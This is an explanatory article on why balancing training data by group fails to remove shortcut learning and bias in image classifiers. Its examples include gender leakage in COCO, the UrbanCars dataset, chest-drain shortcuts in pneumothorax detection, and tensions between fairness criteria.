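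CelebA is a weaker test for models that haven't trained on it. Hosseini and colleagues argue that it no longer challenges models that answer questions about images, since Qwen2-VL already recognises nearly all the blond men. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* objects that such benchmarks cover a narrow task with groups known in advance, whereas a general-purpose model may rely on shortcuts that nobody has thought to label.

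## What balanced data does not fix

Group balancing stops one known attribute from predicting the label. It does not guarantee that the model will ignore gender altogether or treat everyone fairly, though developers who balance a dataset to protect people usually hope for results like these.

### Gender after balancing

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing the data keeps a model from picking up gender. They used photographs of people from COCO, where the task was to name the objects, and from imSitu, where it was to name the activity. They removed images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women, then trained a ResNet-50 on the rest. They trained a second network to predict the person's gender from the first network's output scores, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women, so random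 guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | COCO, all images | COCO, balanced | imSitu, all images | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from the true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from the model's scores | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

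*Amplification* measures how much more the model's scores reveal about gender than they would if its mistakes were random. It is the accuracy in the third row minus the accuracy of guessing gender from the true labels after adding enough random errors to make them as inaccurate as the model. Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but left amplification unchanged.

The researchers' explanation is that photographs contain unlabelled features that correlate with gender. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model can use children as a sign of cooking. Because children also appear more often with women, the model will predict "cooking" too often for women, even if the dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking. Another of their tests fits this explanation. With a black box over every person in the unbalanced COCO images, the second network still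 predicted gender correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with the 58.7% they would expect from labels of the same accuracy.

The amplification figures may be too high, because the second network received yes-or-no labels from the dataset but precise scores from the model, which can carry more information. The measure also doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes about women or about men. But the results are good evidence that equal counts don't stop a model from picking up on gender.

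### Removing one shortcut and strengthening another

Balancing on one attribute can also make a model rely more on a second. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows an urban car (such as a sedan) or a country car (such as a truck) against a background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other.

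The accuracies below follow from the gaps that Li and colleagues report for group subsampling.

| | Standard training | Subsampled on the object | Subsampled on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted as in training | 97.6% | 93.1% | 71.1% |
| Only the object mismatched | 86.6% | 95.6% | 70.8% |
| Only the background mismatched | 82.2% | 32.9% | 66.4% |
| Both mismatched | 28.8% | 30.7% | 64.8% |

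Subsampling on the object removed the model's reliance on the object, but accuracy on cars with a mismatched background fell by 49 points. Accuracy when both the object and the background were mismatched hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at this worst case would have missed both changes.

The group sizes may explain this. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives 4,000 training images per class, of which about 200 have a mismatched object, so subsampling to balance the object keeps about 800 images in total. The background still matches the car in 95% of them, but this leaves only about 40 exceptions to memorise instead of 400, and the model can no longer use the object to predict the class.

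Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that this can happen even with unlimited data. In Alavi's linear model, each feature that is right with probability $p$ adds its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, to the correct answer when it agrees with the label and subtracts them when it doesn't. The model is right if the total is positive. Suppose that the core feature is right 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.20, and that two shortcuts are each right 95% of the time, for a strength of 2.94. For pictures where the core feature is right, the totals are

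| | No shortcut removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background mismatched | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 |
| Both mismatched | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.69 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 |

After the removal, the misleading background outweighs the car because a matching object no longer cancels it. Alavi studied edits that randomise a shortcut, but balancing has the same effect in this model.

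Alavi also proved that removing more shortcuts never lowers *worst-group* accuracy in the model, although accuracy can fall for individual groups. This offers some reassurance to a developer who can fix only one shortcut, but not to people in the groups whose accuracy falls.

Labels for both attributes allow better methods than subsampling. Group DRO, for example, averaged 91.6% accuracy on UrbanCars and reached 75.2% when both clues were wrong. Li and colleagues' method did better, at 96.7% and 90.8%. It swaps backgrounds and objects between images and trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image. It needs no attribute labels, but someone has to know what the shortcuts are.

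### How groups multiply

With two classes and $k$ yes-or-no attributes, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. If each attribute matches the label in 95% of cases, independently of the others, the rarest group in a class of $n$ examples has

$$0.05^k\, n$$

members. A dataset about the size of CelebA, with 160,000 images in two equal classes, would shrink as follows.

| Attributes | Groups | Images in the smallest group | Images left after full balancing |
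|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.5 | probably none |

Even with only two attributes, the rarest groups in UrbanCars have about 10 images each, so subsampling on both attributes leaves about 80 of the 8,000 images. That is probably why average accuracy fell to 71.1%. Reweighting would keep the other images, but it would still depend on the same 10 or so for each of the rarest groups.

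Weaker correlations make it possible to balance more attributes, but the number of groups eventually exceeds the number of images. Even if every attribute were split evenly and unrelated to the label, combining 17 attributes with the label would make more groups than CelebA has images. CelebA's 40 annotated attributes define about 1.1 trillion combinations.

A developer may not have to balance the data for every shortcut. In Alavi's model, removing the strongest shortcuts is enough, provided the core feature then outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. But this only helps with shortcuts that someone has identified.

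### When balancing removes the dependence

Even with a single attribute, whether balancing works depends on how the data came about. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, analysed this with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the simplest case, some unobserved factor $U$ influences both the label $Y$ and the attribute $Z$:

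$$\text{core feature} \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z \rightarrow \text{spurious feature}$$

The label and the spurious feature are connected only through $Z$. If we balance the data so that $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, the spurious feature no longer helps predict the label.

Schrouff and colleagues built a dataset from handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and the colour of a strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image usually matched the answer. On test images where the colour no longer followed the digit, a network trained on the skewed data had an average accuracy of 71.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 38.0%. Balancing the training data raised these to 88.0% and 83.6%, and the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the network's features.

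In another graph, a visible feature depends on the label *and* the attribute:

$$Y \rightarrow \text{colour} \leftarrow Z$$

Fur colour might be like this, since it depends on both the species and its surroundings. In the digit version, the noise had one colour, say red, when $Y$ and $Z$ were both 0, and was blue otherwise. Suppose we balance the data perfectly, so that each of the four groups makes up a quarter of it:

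| | $Z = 0$ | $Z = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Y = 0$ | red | blue |
| $Y = 1$ | blue | blue |

$Y$ and $Z$ are now independent, but the colour still predicts the label. Every red image has $Y = 0$, and two of the three blue groups have $Y = 1$, so a model that used only the colour would be right 75% of the time. The network trained on balanced data of this kind had 90.3% accuracy on similar images. On images whose colour did not depend on the label, its average accuracy fell to 67.2% and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero, probably because it had never seen a red image with $Y = 1$.

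Schrouff and colleagues balanced CelebA and trained a network on 4,096 of its images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average of 83.9%. Further tests suggested that another attribute, related to both hair colour and gender, influences the images. They had no complete causal graph for CelebA, and few developers will have one for their own data, so causal graphs are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting it.

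### The chest drain

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space around the lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A model trained on hospital X-rays can therefore identify many collapsed lungs by detecting the tube.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set and measured the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with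 a drain and 0.77 for those without.

The errors affect the patients who most need a diagnosis. Someone with a drain is already being treated and is usually out of danger, but an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors already knew about the collapse. The study tested a research model and documented no injuries, but a hospital that trusted the overall figure could have put patients at risk.

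Balancing the training data by sex would not solve this problem. Earlier studies had found that such models were more accurate for one sex than the other, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) traced much of this gap to the drains. In one dataset, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. When the researchers made drains equally common among men and women in the test set, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant. The drains are therefore a likely cause of the gap, but adjusting the test set doesn't change the model, which would still miss untreated patients of both sexes.

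To balance the right attribute, a developer needs four groups: X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, each with and without a drain. The main obstacle is that the public datasets lack drain labels. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a separate network to label drains in one large dataset. They kept only its most confident predictions and one image per patient, which left 2,307 training images and a balanced test set of 100. Labels from people can also disagree. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported drains in 80% of the collapsed lungs in the collection they studied, but the crowd-sourced labels that Olesen and colleagues used for the same collection showed them in fewer than half.

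Current medical models still rely on the shortcut. Kina and Petersen trained classifiers on chest X-rays in which 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain and 75% of the other images did not. They then tested the classifiers separately on images that followed this pattern and images that broke it.

| AUC | Follows the pattern | Breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, all layers trained | 0.995 | 0.23 |
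| MedSigLIP, pretrained and frozen | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedImageInsight, pretrained and frozen | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet, scores recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An AUC of 0.23 is far worse than guessing, which gives 0.5. For the last row, the researchers adjusted the DenseNet's scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as though collapsed lungs were equally common in both groups. This beat last-layer retraining, but it requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. It also lowered the AUC on typical cases from 0.995 to 0.73, which removed about half of the DenseNet's advantage over guessing. That loss seems acceptable, because much of the advantage came from spotting the drain.

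Other groups of patients are just as easy to overlook. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) reports that a mammography model missed more abnormalities that appeared as architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the usual audits can't detect failures caused by image characteristics that hospitals don't record. A model trained on data balanced by race, age and sex could still have these problems.

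### Equal accuracy and other kinds of fairness

Worst-group accuracy is only one way to define fair treatment. Schrouff and colleagues list three others, shown here for the hair-colour task.

| Aim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| High worst-group accuracy | The group with the lowest accuracy does as well as possible |
| Equalised odds | Blond men and blond women are equally likely to get the answer "blond", and so are non-blond men and women |
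| Predictive parity | The answer "blond" is right equally often for men and women |
| Demographic parity | The same share of men and women get the answer "blond" |

Demographic parity makes little sense for this task. Blond hair is much more common among the women in CelebA than among the men, so a model that made no mistakes would violate it. The criterion makes more sense for decisions such as who gets a job interview, where the past decisions in the training data may be unfair.

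Equalised odds and predictive parity generally conflict when the condition is more common in one group. Suppose a model detects 80% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of other X-rays, whether or not the patient has a drain, so it satisfies equalised odds. If 75% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, 96% of the flags in that group are correct. If 25% of patients without a drain have a collapsed lung, only 73% of the flags in that group are correct. To make these two percentages equal, a developer would have to accept different error rates for the two groups.

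A model can also treat groups equally and still perform badly. In one of the CelebA tests by Schrouff and colleagues, a penalty on differences between men and women reduced the gap in equalised odds from 0.243 to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy fell from 31.4% to 14.6%, although it varied a lot between runs. The network had apparently stopped identifying most blond people of either gender as blond.

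Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how hard these choices are in practice. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the system used 15 pieces of information to select social assistance applications for further investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigated the project, says the city spent years trying to make it unbiased. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. After the developers reweighted the data, it targeted Dutch nationals and women instead, and the project collapsed. This account is a commentator's summary and doesn't establish that reweighting caused the reversal, but it is still a reason to check every group again on new cases after a correction.

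Balancing also lowers average performance, and the drop can be large when it discards data. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 53.8 to 42.9 on COCO and from 40.1 to 33.9 on imSitu. On CelebA, subsampling reduced the average accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' large network by 6.5 points. The network made about 1,300 more mistakes over the whole test set, while correctly classifying at least 63 more blond men.

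Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the errors harm people, which neither average accuracy nor worst-group accuracy measures. For hair colour, 1,300 extra mistakes are hard to justify. In a hospital, a few hundred false alarms that a radiologist can dismiss might be acceptable in order to find 63 untreated collapsed lungs.
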